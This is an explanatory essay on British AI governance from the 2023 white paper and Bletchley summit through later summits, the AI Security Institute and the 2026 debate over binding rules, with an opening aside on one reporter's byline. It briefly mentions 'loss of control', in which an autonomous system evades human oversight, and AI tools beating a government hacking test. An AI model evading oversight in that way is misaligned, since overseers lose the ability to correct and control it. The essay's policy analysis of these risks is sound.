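No known independent source credits Farah with an article on the Bletchley summit or the UK's AI policy. The Guardian summit reports cited in other works have other reporters' bylines. *AI Safety Summit 2023*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the event, lists two from the opening day, both by Kiran Stacey and Dan Milmo. Nimo Omer also wrote about the summit for the paper. Farah could plausibly have contributed to the coverage, since Farah's beat included AI and reporters often help with stories published under a colleague's name, but any role in it remains unknown.

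### From the white paper to frontier AI

The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new regulator or law. Existing regulators would use the powers they already had to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and seek redress. Ministers said they might later give regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account.

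Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The Financial Conduct Authority already supervises the bank, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and equality law forbids discrimination. A separate AI law might only repeat these rules. Ministers also argued that a detailed statute would soon go out of date and that heavy rules would put off small companies.

The approach works less well where no regulator is in charge. No recruitment regulator oversees employers who use AI to reject job applicants, and an applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Large language models create a further problem because a bank, a school and a hospital can all use the same developer's model. Each regulator sees the product in its own field, but in 2023 none was responsible for examining the model itself before release.

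In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, noted that ministers wanted to make the UK an "AI superpower" and to host a global summit that autumn. It argued that the ambition would succeed only with effective regulation at home.

By then the government had shifted its focus to the most capable models. In the spring of 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce on them, and in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit. The PoliticsHome article published before the event defended this shift on security grounds, arguing that AI could help bad actors design and use biological and cyber weapons. It cited Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had told the US Senate that systems like those expected in 2024 "could be misused on a grand scale". Because such risks cross borders, the article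 called for a global conversation about them.

The white paper was mainly about how organisations use AI, whereas the summit was about what a model might be able to do before anyone uses it. A government can sensibly work on both, but neither policy placed binding duties on the companies that build the models.

### What the summit produced

The guests at Bletchley Park included government ministers, researchers, a few civil society groups and the heads of the leading AI companies. InstaDeep (2023), an AI company that took part, reported that 100 technology leaders were invited, among them Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. It also reported that 28 countries, including the US, the UK and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration.

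In the declaration, the governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused them or their developers failed to control them. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and gave less space to bias, privacy and human rights. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies in response and to meet again. The declaration was not a treaty, and countries faced no penalty for ignoring it.

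On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. China had signed the declaration but was not part of this agreement. Perrigo reported that Sunak offered few details when he announced that the companies would give governments early access to their systems.

The length and depth of access largely determine how useful a test is. Testers who have a model for two months can look for dangerous abilities that testers with three days would miss. They also learn more if they can study a version without its safeguards, since an attacker may later get round them. The agreement set neither the length nor the depth of access. It also left open what would happen if testers found a model dangerous, so the company could still release it.

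Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would carry out the UK's tests. The institute is a government research body, not a regulator, so it can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. Its influence depends on the quality of its work and on whether companies are willing to cooperate. The US announced a similar institute the same week.

The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the state of AI safety and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025. The report reviews research but does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. It covers bias, privacy and the effects of AI on jobs as well as catastrophic risk.

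Shortly before the summit, the largest AI companies published their safety policies at the government's request. *On the UK Summit*, a detailed forum post, called this "an excellent development" because outsiders could now compare the companies' promises and press for better ones. The post also declared the summit a success because it had secured two more, in South Korea and France. That standard is modest, and more realistic than Sunak's. In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, an Associated Press report, Kinnard (2023) records Sunak's claim that the achievements at Bletchley would "tip the balance in favor of humanity".

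### The argument over catastrophic risk

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, organised the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories objected that the event shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and gave too much attention to speculative risks. They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of decisions by algorithms and facing unfair profiling when they applied for loans.

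The critics' case is strongest on who gets to define the problem. Ministers have limited time, and companies that sell AI products have an interest in how ministers spend it. A government that concentrates on what future models might do can put off rules for the products those companies already sell. Peta Masters worried in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the leading developers benefit when they "mystify non-specialists". An official who doesn't understand the technology is likely to defer more to the people who build it. Workers and civil society groups could have supplied evidence that the companies had no reason to bring.

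Defenders of the summit argued that only an international meeting could deal with some of these risks. A British regulator can investigate a British lender on its own, but it can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from releasing a model that helps someone build a weapon. In the declaration, the US and China agreed that the danger was real, at a time when they agreed on little else about technology. The Blavatnik School of Government piece defending the summit also attributed some of the scorn to a British habit of greeting any ministerial announcement with "a torrent of cynicism".

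The critics were right about the guest list, but their claim that catastrophic risk pushed present harms aside is harder to support. The Online Safety Act, which deals with present harms, became law less than a week before the summit. The critics had more reason to complain about workplace AI and automated decisions, since Parliament passed no new protections and in 2025 relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions. But Parliament passed no law on catastrophic risk either, as it presumably would have if the frontier agenda had taken over British lawmaking. A general reluctance to regulate AI better explains the lack of both kinds of law.

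Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Expert witnesses told the committee that the UK's "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms that can quickly reach large numbers of people, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

Some of the risks discussed at Bletchley have also since materialised. *The UK needs better AI governance*, an opinion piece in the financial publication GlobalCapital, cited AI-led cyberattacks on real targets and noted that regulators had flagged the same risks almost six months earlier. This vindicates the people who took AI-enabled attacks seriously in 2023 and strengthens critics' demand for binding rules, since voluntary promises did not prevent the attacks.

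### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. These commitments were more specific than anything the companies had agreed to at Bletchley, but each company set its own limits and no outside body could enforce them.

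France and India co-chaired the Paris meeting in February 2025, which the hosts called the AI Action Summit. techUK, a British technology trade association, said that nearly 100 countries and more than 1,000 participants from business and civil society took part. This wider attendance addressed critics' complaint about the narrow guest list at Bletchley. Much of the programme covered investment, jobs and public benefits. The UK and the US declined to sign the final statement, which British officials said lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. China signed it, although all three countries had agreed on the Bletchley declaration little more than a year earlier.

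India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. Safety was one theme among several, alongside access to computing power and the use of AI in health, farming and education. As the summits grew, they became more representative but less able to settle anything specific about dangerous models, because it is hard for 100 countries to negotiate details such as how long a laboratory should wait before a release.

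### The AI Security Institute

A few days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the announcement narrowed its remit. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The list did not clearly include bias, which had been one of the critics' main concerns in 2023. The remit still covered present harms, such as fraud and child abuse, as well as more distant catastrophes.

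In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) said that by October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. They were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three years after the Bletchley summit, the UK still had to negotiate early access to the most powerful models. Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to them before release.

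The tests have produced findings that ministers could not easily have obtained elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that two OpenAI tools had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. The government can learn from such a result about the attacks that hospitals and energy companies may soon face, even if it can't stop the tools' release.

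### The state of legislation in late 2026

The UK has no general AI law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to create one with a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by a member of either House of Parliament who is not a minister. Holmes wrote in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (2025) that public trust was one of his reasons for introducing it in November 2023. The bill would have set up an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The House of Lords passed it, but it fell when Sunak called the 2024 election. Holmes introduced it again in 2025, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law.

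Labour won that election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. No such bill has followed. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government wanted to be seen as leading the world in this area but was struggling to decide how strict its rules should be and which risks they should cover.

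Ministers have instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill and the rules around it could also guard against cyber risks from AI and "loss of control", in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. One idea was to have organisations identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, quoted Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary".

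A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said it was meant to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026) gave a more alarming account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, on the website UnHerd, arguing that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their products.

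Both accounts may be accurate. Ministers often take a wide power for a limited purpose and leave the detail to later regulations. Smith's concern is reasonable, because a future minister could use the power to its full extent. But until those regulations exist, a foreign AI company has few new obligations.

On 6 December the government ruled out the more direct approach, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. According to Constantin, Reynolds warned that the UK might lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone, and argued that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having companies but no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), a Press Association report, quoted him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. *Reynolds Says Britain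 Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the country would continue to rely on oversight by sector, which is essentially the policy of the 2023 white paper.

Others had asked for more in the week before Reynolds spoke. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wanted testing before release to become the norm. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, used the same BBC programme to call for a pause in AI training. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disputed Reynolds's premise and said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

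The European Union offers some evidence on whether companies would really leave. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice instead of withdrawing. Meta refused to sign, and had earlier kept some models out of Europe. The EU is also a far larger market than the UK, so a company might accept rules there that it would not accept in the UK. Reynolds's fear therefore has some basis, but the European experience suggests delays and selective withdrawals more than a general exit.

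The AI Security Institute has more to lose than ordinary customers. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reported that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator. Companies may be less willing to share unfinished models with researchers whose findings could lead to a fine or a ban. A legal duty to submit models for testing would address that problem only if the UK could enforce it against US companies, which Reynolds evidently doubts.
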